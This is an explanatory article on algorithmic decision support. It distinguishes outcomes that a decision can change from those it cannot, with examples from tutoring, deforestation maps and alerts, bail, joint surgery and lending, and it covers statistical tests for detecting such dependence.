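# Decision-dependent and decision-independent outcomes in algorithmic decision support

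## What does it mean for an outcome to depend on the decision?

Algorithmic decision support uses a statistical model's predictions to inform a decision by a person or an organisation. Judges see a score for the chance that a defendant will miss a court date, lenders see a probability of default, and school counsellors see a list of students who may drop out. In many of these uses, but not all, the decision can change the outcome that the model predicts. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, named outcomes that the decision can change decision-dependent and those it cannot change decision-independent, though economists and statisticians had already made much the same distinction in other words. The difference affects what a developer should train a model to predict and how anyone can check that the model does some good.

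Suppose a high school has a limited number of maths tutors. It trains a model on the grades and attendance of past students, and the model estimates each new student's probability of failing the course. Students with high probabilities get a tutor.

The European Union's deforestation regulation rules out coffee from land that lost its forest after 31 December 2020, so a coffee importer needs to know where natural forest stood at that date. Neumann and Stanton (2025), in *Separating natural forests from other tree cover with AI*, describe a Google model for this purpose. It uses a year of satellite images, plus elevation and slope, to estimate the likelihood that each 10-by-10-metre square of land was natural forest in 2020. The resulting map is about 92% accurate against an independent dataset. The importer looks up a plot and decides whether to buy from it.

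Both machine learning models turn measurements into probabilities, and both will be wrong about some cases. But a student who would have failed may pass with a tutor's help, while no purchase by the importer can change where the forest stood in 2020.

### Features, prediction, decision, outcome

Talk of "the algorithm" tends to run together four things that the rest of the subject needs to keep apart.

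| | Features (X) | Prediction | Decision (D) | Outcome (Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutoring | Grades, attendance | Probability of failing maths | Tutor or no tutor | Student fails or passes |
| Forest mapping | Satellite images, elevation, slope | Probability that a plot was natural forest in 2020 | Buy from the plot or not | Plot was or was not natural forest in 2020 |

Raji, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Predictions and Interventions*, break down lending, sepsis care, dropout prevention and pretrial release along similar lines. Between prediction and decision, they add a step called assessment, in which someone turns a probability into a category such as "at risk", usually by picking a threshold. They also argue that a prediction affects outcomes only through decisions. For example, a prediction that a student has an 80% chance of dropping out can help the student only if a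 counsellor acts on it.

One objection is that a student who learns her own score may become discouraged even if no counsellor acts on it. The scheme can account for this by treating disclosure of the score as a separate decision, but whoever lists the decisions must remember to include it.

### Potential outcomes and the two definitions

An outcome depends on a decision if a different decision would have changed it. Statisticians express this using potential outcomes. For each case and each available decision d, the potential outcome Y(d) is the outcome the case would have if the decision-maker chose d. For example, let d = 1 mean that a student gets a tutor, d = 0 mean that the student does not, and Y = 1 mean that the student fails. A student with Y(0) = 1 and Y(1) = 0 would fail without a tutor but pass with one.

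*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) sets out two assumptions that usually come with the notation. Consistency means that the recorded outcome is the potential outcome for the decision actually made, or Y = Y(D). No interference means that one student's result does not depend on who else gets a tutor. This second assumption can fail in a classroom, where a tutored student may help a friend or stop disrupting the lesson.

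We can observe only one potential outcome for each case. If a student had a tutor and passed, we cannot observe how she would have done without one. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

With the notation in place, the definitions are short:

- An outcome is **decision-independent** if, for every case, Y(d) is the same for every available d.
- An outcome is **decision-dependent** if, for at least some cases, Y(d) differs between available decisions.

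Because independence must hold in every case, course failure is decision-dependent as long as tutoring changes the result for at least one student, even though many students will pass and some will fail with or without a tutor. An average effect of zero does not establish independence either. If tutoring causes five students in a hundred to pass who would otherwise have failed, and causes another five to fail who would otherwise have passed, perhaps by taking up time they needed for something else, the average of Y(1) − Y(0) is zero even though the decision affected ten students' results.

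"Available" matters too. A school that has no tutors, and can only send a letter home, has to ask whether the letter changes anything.

When an outcome is decision-independent, Y(0), Y(1) and the recorded Y are all the same number, so a single prediction serves any purpose the decision-maker has. Otherwise, a model could predict several different quantities. In *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019) contrast the chance of a bad outcome under past decisions with its chance under the decision now being considered, and point out that the two are equal when decisions have no effect on outcomes. Tutoring can affect outcomes, so the developer of a model for a tutoring programme has to say which one it is meant to estimate.

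A related term is outcome performativity, in which a prediction about a person causally influences that person's outcome. Kim and Perdomo (2022), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, model it by letting the probability of the outcome depend on both the person's features and the prediction (or decision) the person receives. Their example is a school early-warning system, where the system's score for a student affects whether she later graduates but not her past test results.

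An outcome can depend on the decision without depending on the prediction when nobody acts on the prediction. Liu and colleagues mention a large pilot study that gave randomly chosen employment caseworkers a tool recommending job programmes, which the caseworkers largely ignored. A jobseeker's prospects may well have depended on the choice of programme, but the tool's output had little chance to affect them.

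### The causal diagram

Guerdan and colleagues explain their distinction with a causal diagram, a graph in which an arrow from A to B means that A influences B. The diagram has five main elements. X represents the features the model uses. Z represents what the human decision-maker knows and the model does not, such as what a social worker hears on a phone call. D is the decision, which may combine human judgement with the algorithm's output. Y* is the outcome people care about, and Y is the proxy label, the recorded quantity that stands in for Y*.

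X has an arrow to the decision, D, and Z has an arrow only to the human's part of it. Lines without arrowheads connect X and Z to the outcomes, because the direction of influence varies by field. Poor grades may contribute to dropping out, for example, whereas a disease produces the test results that help a doctor detect it. An outcome is decision-dependent if an arrow from D to Y and Y* belongs in the diagram, and decision-independent otherwise. Four of the five sources of bias that Guerdan and colleagues list arise only when that arrow is present.

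The decision affects both Y and Y*, possibly in different ways. Enrolling a patient in a treatment programme can raise the recorded cost of her care while improving her health. A model that uses cost as a proxy for illness would then misclassify her improvement as a decline.

The diagram also covers tasks in which the label is a person's opinion, such as whether an online comment is toxic. Guerdan and colleagues class these as decision-independent. That seems right for a moderator deciding whether to remove a comment, since removing it doesn't change the raters' view of its wording.

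### Offering help and granting opportunities

Where the arrow is present, Guerdan and colleagues distinguish two policy settings.

In **selective intervention**, an organisation helps people who would be at high risk without that help. Examples include tutoring and the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, whose developers wanted to estimate a child's risk of maltreatment before any intervention by the county. The relevant quantity is the baseline risk, E[Y(0)|X], which is the chance of the bad outcome for people with features X if nobody intervenes.

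In **selective opportunity**, an organisation grants something that people want, such as a loan or release on bail, while trying to avoid a default or a new crime. A lender wants to know the chance that an applicant would default if she got the loan, which is E[Y(1)|X]. Both settings call for causal inference, because the organisation needs the outcome under one decision and its records mix outcomes from different decisions.

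The exact wording of the outcome matters a great deal in lending. An applicant whom the bank refuses cannot default on the loan, so "default on this loan" is uninformative for her, but "insolvency within two years" is still informative. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, use a similar example, in which a loan may keep an applicant solvent and a refusal may help push the same applicant into bankruptcy.

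Some decisions don't fit clearly into either setting. Liu and colleagues note that supervised release before trial can mean an electronic tag in one place and a counsellor with access to social services in another. A judge who orders it may be offering help or granting restricted freedom, depending on the local programme and on whether the defendant would otherwise have been in jail or at home.

### The umbrella and the rain dance

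The best-known statement of the underlying idea comes from economics and predates these labels. In *Prediction Policy Problems*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015) argue that not every policy choice needs a causal study. They imagine two policymakers. One faces a drought and must decide whether to pay for a rain dance. The other sees clouds and must decide whether to take an umbrella to work. The first needs to know whether the dance would cause rain, while the second only needs to know how likely rain is.

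Let π(D, Y) be the payoff from decision D when the outcome, here the amount of rain, is Y. (Kleinberg and colleagues write X₀ for the decision.) A change in D can alter the payoff directly, and it can also alter Y, which then alters the payoff. The chain rule adds up the two routes:

dπ/dD = ∂π/∂D + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂D)

Kleinberg and colleagues call the first term prediction. The policymaker knows the payoff function, but the direct value of an umbrella depends on how much it will rain, so she has to forecast Y to calculate that value. They call the second term causation because it contains ∂Y/∂D, the effect of the decision on the outcome.

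Umbrellas have no effect on rain. So ∂Y/∂D = 0, the causation term vanishes, and a good forecast is all anyone needs. A rain dance has no direct effect on the payoff, so ∂π/∂D = 0, the prediction term vanishes, and everything turns on whether dancing brings rain. (This ignores the dancers' fee. A fixed fee would put a constant in the first term, and nobody needs a weather forecast to know a constant.)

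Derivatives are an awkward fit for yes-or-no decisions, but potential outcomes give the same split. The gain from acting is π(1, Y(1)) − π(0, Y(0)). Adding and subtracting π(1, Y(0)) turns this into:

[π(1, Y(0)) − π(0, Y(0))] + [π(1, Y(1)) − π(1, Y(0))]

The first bracket is the direct value of acting with the outcome held fixed. The second is the value of any change the action makes to the outcome. For the umbrella, Y(1) = Y(0), so the second bracket is zero. Suppose getting soaked is worth −10 and carrying the umbrella is worth −1. With a probability p of rain, the first bracket averages 10p − 1, so the umbrella is worth taking when the chance of rain is above 10%.

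To apply the same calculation to tutoring, let h be the harm from a failed course and c the cost of a tutor, so that π = −hY − cD. The first bracket is then −c, and the second is h × (Y(0) − Y(1)), which contains the whole benefit of tutoring. With these payoffs, tutoring has the same structure as the rain dance. A forecast of failure still helps to rule out students who would pass anyway, since they have nothing to gain from a tutor, but it cannot distinguish students who would pass only with a tutor from those who would fail regardless.

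Whether a student fails a course can depend on the decision to offer tutoring. *Not Too Late* (Guryan, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) reports two randomised trials in Chicago high schools of a programme with one tutor for every two students, for 50 minutes each school day. In the first trial, with 2,633 students, taking part cut maths course failures by 48%. Results at larger scale are less encouraging. The University of Chicago Education Lab (2025) reports that students get far less tutoring than the programmes intend, but that it still improves learning on average. *Stabilising Learner Trajectories* (2025) links support guided by a risk model to fewer course failures among at-risk students, though this evidence is weaker than a randomised trial because the comparison relies on statistical adjustment.

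Kleinberg and colleagues' own list of prediction problems includes predicting which young people are at highest risk in order to target interventions at them. This example seems out of place, because ∂Y/∂D is not zero if the interventions work. Guerdan and colleagues trace the habit of treating decisions and outcomes as unrelated to this way of framing policy problems.

Raji and colleagues offer a partial defence, holding that prediction is enough when the decision-maker already knows exactly how the decision changes the result. Jail comes close to this for some outcomes. A jailed defendant can hardly commit a new crime on the street, so a judge can concentrate on forecasting what would happen on release. The causation term is still present in such a case, but it needs no further study. Nobody knows as well how much a tutor will help a given student.

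### The label belongs to a pair

Neither outcomes nor whole sectors can be permanently classified as decision-dependent or decision-independent, because Y(d) involves both an outcome and a set of decisions, and changing either can change the classification. In the umbrella example, taking the umbrella affects whether a person gets wet but not whether it rains.

The same outcome can be decision-dependent for one decision and decision-independent for another. Suppose the school uses its failure forecast to decide how many rooms to book for summer classes. If the booking changes nothing during term, the number of students who fail is decision-independent for that purpose, even though it was decision-dependent when the school used the same forecast from the same model to direct tutors. Kleinberg and colleagues, apparently without meaning to, give an example of both cases when they describe predicting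 how long a worker will be unemployed to help the worker choose a savings rate and a job-search strategy. The search strategy is meant to shorten unemployment, while a savings rate that the worker sets beforehand probably has little influence on its length (though larger savings might let someone hold out for a better offer).

The sector also doesn't determine whether an outcome depends on the decision. Eight days before the map of 2020 forests, Google announced another forest model, which Purves and Stanton (2025) describe in *Forecasting the future of forests with AI*. It forecasts which land will lose its trees next, so that governments can direct conservation money there and companies can manage their supply chains. Purves and Stanton call the forecast "a tool designed to change a future outcome". Both the map and the forecast use satellite data about forests, but only the forecast concerns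 an outcome that decisions can still change.

A single decision can have both outcomes that depend on it and outcomes that don't. In the Chicago trials, tutoring clearly changed maths failures. Its estimated effect on graduating on time was 1.3 percentage points, but the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero, so we can't tell from these trials whether graduating on time depends on tutoring.

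The time window can matter as much as the choice of outcome. In their main example, Kleinberg and colleagues predict which older Americans will die too soon after a hip or knee replacement to benefit from it. In their data, 1.4% of patients died within a month of surgery and another 4.2% in the following eleven months. They predicted only the later deaths, because the operation itself may have caused some of the earlier ones. Treating the later deaths as a pure prediction problem assumes that the operation doesn't affect whether a patient who survives the first month also survives the year.

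## How can you tell which kind of task you have?

A developer can usually classify a task before collecting any data, by working out how the decision could affect the outcome. The procedure has four steps:

1. Name the decision and its alternatives. "Support struggling students" is too vague, but "give this student a daily maths tutor from October, or don't" is specific enough. If the student or her teacher will see the score, showing it to them is also a decision.
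2. Name the outcome and its date. If the date comes before the decision, stop here. A decision cannot change the past, so the outcome is decision-independent.
3. List every path from the decision to the outcome, including paths that nobody intends. A tutor may teach the student some algebra, but the sessions may also take her out of another class.
4. Imagine that someone locks the prediction in a drawer and the decision-maker does the opposite of what she did. If the outcome would be the same in every case, it is decision-independent.

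The coffee importer stops at step 2, because the state of a plot in 2020 was fixed before any purchase. The tutoring programme reaches step 4, where tutoring would change some students' results.

The date in step 2 is when the outcome happened, which may be earlier than when somebody recorded it. If a nurse draws blood on Monday and treatment starts on Tuesday, the treatment cannot affect the test result, even if the laboratory reports it on Friday.

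Both parts of step 4 are necessary. Hiding recommendations that caseworkers already ignore does not show whether the caseworkers' own choices affect the outcome, and reversing the tutoring decision would not undo the discouragement of a student who has read her score.

Some effects appear only when step 4 covers a whole programme. Cancelling one forest patrol might make no difference to the plot it would have visited, but cancelling every patrol might lead landowners across the region to clear more forest, because they would no longer expect a fine.

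This reasoning can reveal a path from the decision to the outcome, but measuring the effect takes data. Until the data exist, it is safer to treat a plausible path as real, because a developer who wrongly assumes independence may overlook all the good or harm the decision does.

### Changing the outcome, the record or the features

People often confuse a change in the outcome with two other effects. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) sorts the effects of automated decisions by the part of the system they alter, and its lending examples clearly show how the three effects differ.

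| What changes | Lending example | Does this make the outcome decision-dependent? |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome | A lender charges a risky applicant more interest, and the higher payments make her more likely to default | Yes |
| Whether anyone records the outcome | A lender finds out whether applicants repay only if it lends to them | No |
| The features | Applicants open several credit lines to look better to the lender | No, if their ability to repay stays the same |

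All three can occur at once in the same bank. Pagan and colleagues use the term "outcome feedback loop" only when the altered outcome returns to the system, for example as training data. Decision dependence doesn't require that, since a higher interest rate can cause a default even if the bank never retrains its model.

Statisticians use the term "selective labels" when records exist only for cases that received a particular decision. Guerdan and colleagues list these among the problems that arise only with decision-dependent outcomes, but selective labels seem to occur with decision-independent outcomes too. For example, a biopsy cannot change whether a tumour was there on the day of the mammogram, but the hospital may never find out without one.

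Changes to features are harder to spot because people respond to the rule, often before anyone has decided their case. Pagan and colleagues describe a college that publishes its admission criteria. Some applicants prepare for the entrance test without becoming better qualified, which changes their features but not their later performance. Others study harder and become better students, so the criteria change the outcome as well. Step 4 will reveal this change if it covers the whole admissions policy. Pagan and colleagues add that researchers often don't clearly distinguish these two responses.

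### Forest cover now and next year

A patrol tomorrow can't change whether a plot has trees today, but it may change whether the plot has trees next year. If patrols use satellite alerts to decide where to go, an alert can lead to a visit and then a fine, which may stop the clearing or deter the neighbours.

Measuring this effect is difficult because patrols go where clearing is worst. *DETER-ing Deforestation in the Amazon* (Assunção, Gandour and Rocha, 2023) uses cloud cover to get round this. Brazil's DETER system sends near-real-time alerts to environmental authorities, but it cannot detect clearings under cloud. Cloud cover therefore affects where the authorities go for reasons unrelated to how much clearing is happening. An earlier version of the study, *DETERring Deforestation in the Amazon* (2017), confirmed that cloud cover was correlated with fines, its measure of law enforcement.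 The 2023 version concludes that monitoring and enforcement reduced deforestation. The comparison works only if clouds don't affect clearing in some other way, such as through the rain they bring.

A randomised trial in Peru avoids that assumption, but its estimate is less precise. Slough, Kopas and Urpelainen (2021), in *Satellite-based deforestation alerts with training and incentives for patrolling facilitate community monitoring*, studied 76 indigenous communities, of which 39 were randomly assigned to a monitoring programme. In each of these 39, three monitors received monthly alerts, training and pay for patrols. In the first year, the programme reduced tree loss by an estimated 8.4 hectares per community, or 52% of the average loss in the comparison group. The 95% confidence interval ran from a reduction of 19.4 hectares to an increase of 2.6. The estimated reduction in the second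 year was 3.3 hectares, and the interval again included zero. Because the programme combined alerts with paid patrols, the trial cannot isolate the effect of the alerts.

Results also vary by region. A different alert system, GLAD, had an effect in Africa but not on other continents. Moffette, who studied it, told NASA that one reason was that GLAD added more to existing efforts in Africa. Countries such as Indonesia and Peru already showed some signs of using monitoring systems.

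This is enough evidence to treat next year's clearing as decision-dependent where patrols follow alerts, though the size of the effect is uncertain. Recent trends fit that view but don't prove it. *Amazon deforestation on pace to be the lowest on record, says Brazil* (Mongabay, 2026) reports that DETER detected 1,325 square kilometres of clearing between August 2025 and January 2026, down from 2,050 a year earlier. *Decline in deforestation alerts highlights the impact of public policies* (Subtil, 2026) reports that by June 2026, alerts since August 2025 were down 37.2%, and quotes a Brazilian research institute's science director who credits government policy.

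A fall in detected clearing can also mean that landowners have learned to avoid detection. *Are Brazil's Deforesters Avoiding Detection?* (Richards, Arima and colleagues, 2016) compares PRODES, Brazil's official annual deforestation survey, with Global Forest Change, an independent satellite dataset. Their totals broadly matched until 2008, when the government began using PRODES for enforcement. Afterwards, PRODES showed about 5,000 square kilometres of loss a year, while Global Forest Change stayed around 10,000. PRODES ignored clearings smaller than 6.25 hectares, as well as dry forest and regrown forest. Richards and colleagues estimate that it missed nearly 9,000 square kilometres in all because landowners shifted their clearing to these unmonitored places and plot sizes.

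Fires may explain some of that gap. Global Forest Change showed jumps in forest loss in 2010 and 2012, when fires also jumped, and not every fire is a deliberate clearing. But the gap was widest in northern Mato Grosso and north-eastern Pará, where landowners had the most to gain from new farmland and probably knew most about the monitoring. If Richards and colleagues are right, enforcement had all three effects, deterring some clearing of large patches, leaving other clearing out of the official record and changing the size and location of the plots that people cleared. The researchers recommend keeping scientific monitoring separate from enforcement, so that landowners have less reason to evade the scientific survey.

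### Deaths after joint replacement

Kleinberg and colleagues left out deaths in the first month after surgery, which removed the most obvious way for the decision to affect the outcome. Surgery could still affect later deaths, since an infection in the new joint may kill a patient months later, and a patient who can walk again may become fitter and live longer. Step 4 cannot rule out these effects, but they are probably small compared with those of age and existing illness in the patients the model ranks as riskiest.

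The exclusion also limits the forecast to later deaths, so it omits the risk of death on the operating table. A surgeon needs to know that risk because such a death is a strong reason not to have operated.

The training data contain only patients who had the operation, so the model estimates E[Y(1)|X], the chance of a later death given surgery. This is the right quantity for judging whether a patient will live long enough to enjoy a new hip, even if surgery has some effect on survival. The estimate is less reliable for the people whom Kleinberg and colleagues propose to treat instead, because they were eligible for surgery but had not had it, and the training data include no such patients.

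Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) raise a different objection in *Against Predictive Optimization*. They argue that the model predicts who will die but not who will benefit, and that it treats everyone with the same risk of death as gaining equally from surgery. Some patients survive the year with severe complications, and some take much longer than others to recover.

Kleinberg and colleagues had anticipated part of this and checked whether the riskiest patients might also have needed surgery most. As signs of need, they used physical therapy, joint injections and visits to doctors for joint pain. None varied significantly with predicted risk. That supports withholding surgery from patients who will soon die, but doesn't show who should have it instead. An article from Stanford Graduate School of Business on the economist Susan Athey's work calls finding the patients who would benefit most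 a much harder problem.

The disagreement is partly about whether to count pain relief as part of the outcome Y or the payoff π. If Y is death within a year, pain relief belongs to π, which Kleinberg and colleagues treat as known. If Y is how much pain the patient has after a year, surgery changes Y, and the surgeon faces a rain-dance problem.

### Toxicity labels

Guerdan and colleagues class annotators' ratings of online comments as decision-independent. The procedure gives the same answer as long as the annotators worked before the moderator acted and without seeing the model's output. Suppose a company speeds up labelling by showing annotators the model's score first. Some may defer to it and give different labels than they would if the score were hidden. In that case the outcome depends on the decision to show the score, even though the comment's wording is the same.

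Other outcomes in content moderation can depend on the decision to remove a comment. If a platform uses reader complaints as its label, removing a comment stops further complaints about it, so the count stays low however offensive the comment was. If the platform predicts whether a conversation will turn hostile within the hour, removing a comment may prevent the hostility. Separately, if users learn to misspell insults to get past the filter, they change the features without becoming more polite.

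### Re-arrest after bail

In one example, a judge can only release or detain a defendant, and the outcome is re-arrest for a new street crime before trial. Guerdan and colleagues note that re-arrest is observed only among released defendants. Detention prevents such a re-arrest, so the outcome is decision-dependent. The records of detained defendants aren't missing any re-arrests that happened, but they lack Y(1), whether the defendant would have been re-arrested if released.

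If Y(0) = 0 for everyone in jail, the effect of release, Y(1) − Y(0), equals Y(1). A forecast of what released defendants do can therefore be enough for the judge, even though detention changes the outcome.

The shortcut fails once the judge has more options. Liu and colleagues list detention, money bail, release without conditions, and release with conditions such as supervision. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that a higher bail amount can increase reoffending and that a reminder of the court date reduces failures to appear. Two released defendants with the same features may have different risks because of what the judge ordered, so Y(1) no longer refers to a single potential outcome.

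A longer time window causes the same problem. Courts often track reoffending over two years, and many detained defendants will be released within that time. They can then reoffend, so Y(0) is no longer zero for everyone, and the judge needs to know whether time in jail makes a later arrest more or less likely.

### One dropout score for budgets and tutors

A school district might use a single dropout score both to set next year's budget and to assign tutors. Wang and colleagues mention a student whose predicted risk of dropping out is high because she is about to move to another city. She counts like any other departing student in the budget, but she is a poor choice for tutoring because it won't stop her family from moving.

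The two uses also need different numbers. Suppose 200 of 1,000 students would drop out without tutors, and the planned tutoring will keep 40 of them in school. The budget office should plan for 160 departures, while the tutoring office needs to start from the 200 and work out which 40 it can keep. If the budget office uses baseline risk scores, it will expect 40 too many departures even if the scores are accurate. With accurate scores for risk under the tutoring plan, some students will appear safe because they are due to get a tutor, and a counsellor who reads those scores as baseline risk may take the tutor away.

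Dropout is probably decision-independent for a budget office that is only ordering textbooks. It may be decision-dependent if a low enrolment forecast leads the district to dismiss teachers, because that could drive more students away.

### When a small effect can be ignored

Few future outcomes meet the definition of independence exactly. In practice, a decision's effect on the outcome matters if ignoring it would change the decision. Ignoring it leads to a wrong choice only when the value of the change in the outcome has the opposite sign to the direct value of acting and is larger in magnitude.

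Take surgery again, with invented numbers. Let an operation be worth 10 to a patient who survives the year and −3 to one who dies anyway, and let each death that the operation causes cost 500. If q is the chance of dying without surgery and e is the extra chance that surgery adds, the average gain is:

10(1 − q) − 3q − 500e = 10 − 13q − 500e

With e = 0, surgery is worthwhile for patients whose risk is below 77%. If surgery adds one death per thousand patients, the threshold falls to 73%, and the choice changes only for the few patients whose risk is between the two thresholds. If it adds 20 deaths per thousand, the gain is zero or less for everyone, and a surgeon who ignored the effect would be wrong about nearly every patient she chose to operate on.

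Tutoring has no direct value, so its effect on dropout is its whole benefit, even if that effect is small. If tutors keep ten students in a thousand from dropping out, a budget office with a margin of 3% can ignore those ten students, but the official deciding whether to pay for the tutors has to count them.

The size of an effect can also differ between places that run similar programmes. Liu and colleagues contrast a randomised trial at Georgia State University, in which data-guided advising raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points, with an observational study of Wisconsin's dropout warning system that suggested little or no effect. In the Peruvian trial, Slough and colleagues estimated a reduction of 22 hectares in the half of communities at higher risk of deforestation, though the interval also included zero, and found no evidence of an effect in the lower-risk half. A forecaster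 might reasonably ignore patrols in the lower-risk communities but account for them in the higher-risk ones.

### Are pure prediction problems common or rare?

Kleinberg and colleagues argue that prediction problems are common and important because the value of an action often depends on an uncertain outcome, and the decision-maker then needs a forecast. They say economists had neglected these problems by concentrating on causal effects. Besides surgery and bail, their examples include identifying the most effective teachers, choosing which premises to inspect for hygiene and judging whether borrowers are creditworthy.

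Wang and colleagues answer that such problems are rare. They searched 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible cases of what they call predictive optimization, and studied eight in detail, including tools for bail, lending and hiring. They say they found no problem in which the best intervention could be identified without causal modelling. They argue that a forecast seldom makes it obvious what to do. It doesn't show who will respond to help, and the resulting decision may alter the outcome, as when a higher loan premium makes repayment less likely. They also worry that forecasting narrows the choices people consider. For example, judges who are given a risk score may focus on whom to detain and never consider sending reminders of court dates.

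By this procedure, some examples on Kleinberg and colleagues' list are more clearly decision-independent than others. Hygiene inspections are a good example, because the decision to inspect doesn't affect whether a kitchen is dirty when the inspector walks in, provided the owner had no warning. It can affect whether the kitchen is dirty the next month, since a bad report may make the owner clean it. Lending is a weaker example, because the terms of a loan affect repayment. Kleinberg and colleagues were aware that people adapt, since they suggest studying how people change their behaviour when regulators change the algorithms that target inspections.

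Researchers disagree partly because they use different tests. Kleinberg and colleagues ask whether the decision changes the outcome in the forecast. Wang and colleagues ask whether finding the best intervention takes causal knowledge, a much harder test to pass. Even carrying an umbrella relies on knowing that umbrellas keep people dry, though nobody needs a study to establish that. The first test is enough when the options are few and their effects are well understood, but the second is better for choosing among unfamiliar interventions.

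Liu and colleagues also hold that predictions used in social institutions act as interventions. Their many co-authors include all four people who wrote *Against Predictive Optimization*, so the paper adds less independent support than the number of authors might suggest.

Neither side has measured how common these problems are. Kleinberg and colleagues list examples, which they admit reflect what they could imagine predicting. Wang and colleagues searched more systematically, but they included only machine learning that predicts a person's future in order to make a decision about that person. Decision dependence is most likely in such cases. Their definition excludes forest maps and Google's estimates of travel time. A survey that included such systems would find many more umbrella problems, although decisions could still affect the outcome in some of them. For example, one driver who takes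 a recommended road hardly affects the traffic, but the forecast can become wrong if thousands take it together.

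## How can dependence be tested with data?

A prediction can change an outcome through a decision only if it changes what somebody decides and that decision changes the outcome. In the tutoring example, the score has to affect who gets a tutor, and having a tutor has to affect who fails.

An experimenter can randomise either the prediction or the decision. Randomising the prediction, for instance by showing a counsellor the scores of some students but not others, tests whether predictions affect outcomes through decisions. Randomising the decision, as the Chicago trials did with tutoring, tests only whether the decision affects the outcome.

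A warning's effect on the outcome is its effect on the decision multiplied by the decision's effect on the outcome. Suppose a tutor lowers any student's chance of failing from 30% to 20%, and a warning from the model raises the chance of getting a tutor from 20% to 60%. Then 28% of students without a warning fail, compared with 24% of students with one. The difference is only 4 points, although tutoring lowers the risk by 10, because the warning changes the decision for only 40% of students. If counsellors ignore the warnings, the two failure rates are the same, however good the tutors are.

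*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which giving a judge risk scores barely changed bail decisions on average. The judge got a printout of the defendant's scores, with a recommendation about bail, only if the case number ended in an even digit. In the first 1,891 cases, the judge released 705 defendants in each group on a signed promise to return, without cash bail. That was 74% of defendants with a printout and 75% of those without. About 27% and 28% respectively went on to commit a new crime. Because the two groups received nearly the same decisions, these similar crime rates don't show that bail has no effect on crime. Opposite changes may also have cancelled out in the averages, since there were some signs that the scores made the judge more lenient with women and stricter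 with high-risk men.

*Early warning systems for more effective student counselling in higher education* reports that a warning system at a Dutch university accurately identified at-risk students, but giving the warnings to counsellors did not reduce dropout. Counsellors may not have changed the help they gave, or they may have changed it without affecting dropout. To tell which happened, an experimenter needs a record of the help each student got.

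With such a record, the experimenter can also estimate the second link from a trial that randomised only the first. In the tutoring example, the warning lowered failures by 4 points and raised tutoring by 40 points. Dividing 4 by 40 gives an estimate that tutoring lowered failures by 10 points among the students whose tutoring depended on the warning. This estimate is valid only if the warning affects failure through tutoring alone.

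The experiment itself can weaken the effect of scores on decisions. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, argue that a judge who sees scores in only some cases may ignore them all to treat defendants consistently, even if she would use scores that came with every case. Reactions can also change with practice, as users learn to trust a tool or grow tired of its alerts. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance dealt with such changes. They propose randomising the decision-makers, so that some always see the scores, some never do, and others start or stop on randomly chosen dates.

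### Comparing high-scored and low-scored people

Comparing the outcomes of people with high scores and people with low scores is simpler, but it doesn't show dependence. Days with an 80% forecast of rain are wetter than days with a 10% forecast, but the forecast doesn't make it rain. Gower-Winter and Krempl point out that developers train a classifier to separate two groups that differ, so the comparison will often suggest an effect where there is none.

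Comparing the failure rates of tutored and untutored students can also miss a real effect. Suppose half of the students with high risk scores would fail without tutors, and tutoring lowers this to 20%. If 20% of the untutored students with low risk scores also fail, the two groups have the same failure rate, even though tutoring has kept 30 in every 100 high-scored students from failing.

### Randomising the prediction

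Gower-Winter and Krempl's test breaks the connection between a person's features and the prediction by using a coin toss. For course failure, it works like this:

1. Choose a set of students and a significance threshold, usually 0.05.
2. For each student, toss a fair coin to assign the prediction "will fail" or "will pass", ignoring grades, attendance and everything else.
3. Let the school act on the prediction, and wait for the result.
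4. Count the passes and failures in each group.
5. Compare the groups with a chi-squared test, which measures how far the counts are from what chance alone would lead us to expect. If the p-value is at or below the threshold, conclude that the predictions affect the outcome.

Because the predictions come from coin flips, a developer can run the test before training any model. With an older method, the developer waits until a model is in use, then checks whether it identifies a different share of true cases than it did on historical data. In Gower-Winter and Krempl's simulations, their reconstruction of that method gave less consistent results and needed more data than the coin-flip test. The share can also change for reasons unrelated to dependence, such as a different intake of students.

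Let α₀ be the failure rate among students whom the coin predicted to pass, and α₁ the rate among those it predicted to fail. The formula for the number of students needed in each group is:

N = χ² × [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²] / [2(α₀ − α₁)²]

Here χ² is the critical value the test statistic has to reach, 3.841 for a threshold of 0.05. If every student predicted to fail gets a tutor and nobody else does, the rates might be α₀ = 30% and α₁ = 20%. Then N = 3.841 × 0.75 / 0.02, or about 144.

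With 144 students in each group, we would expect 43.2 failures in one and 28.8 in the other. If the predictions made no difference, we would expect 36 failures and 108 passes in each group. All four counts differ from these values by 7.2, so the statistic is 2 × 7.2²/36 + 2 × 7.2²/108 = 3.84, which just reaches the critical value.

Gower-Winter and Krempl describe N as the minimum for reliable detection, but a test with 144 students per group has a power of only about one half. Real counts vary by chance, so about half the time the statistic will fall short of 3.841 and the test will miss a real effect of this size. For 80% power, the school needs roughly 290 students per group. If counsellors follow the warnings only some of the time, so that the failure rates are 28% and 24%, it needs about 1,900 per group.

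### Effects too small to detect

Halving the gap between the two rates roughly quadruples the number of people needed. A school would need about 16,000 students per group to have even a one-in-two chance of detecting a fall from 30% to 29%.

Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for the pairs of values at which a test cannot tell α₀ from α₁ with the cases available. By their formula, a school with 100 students per group and a 30% failure rate without tutoring cannot expect to detect a reduction of less than about 12 percentage points. In their simulations, ten cases per group were enough to detect a very large difference between the rates, but 10,000 were too few when the rates were almost equal.

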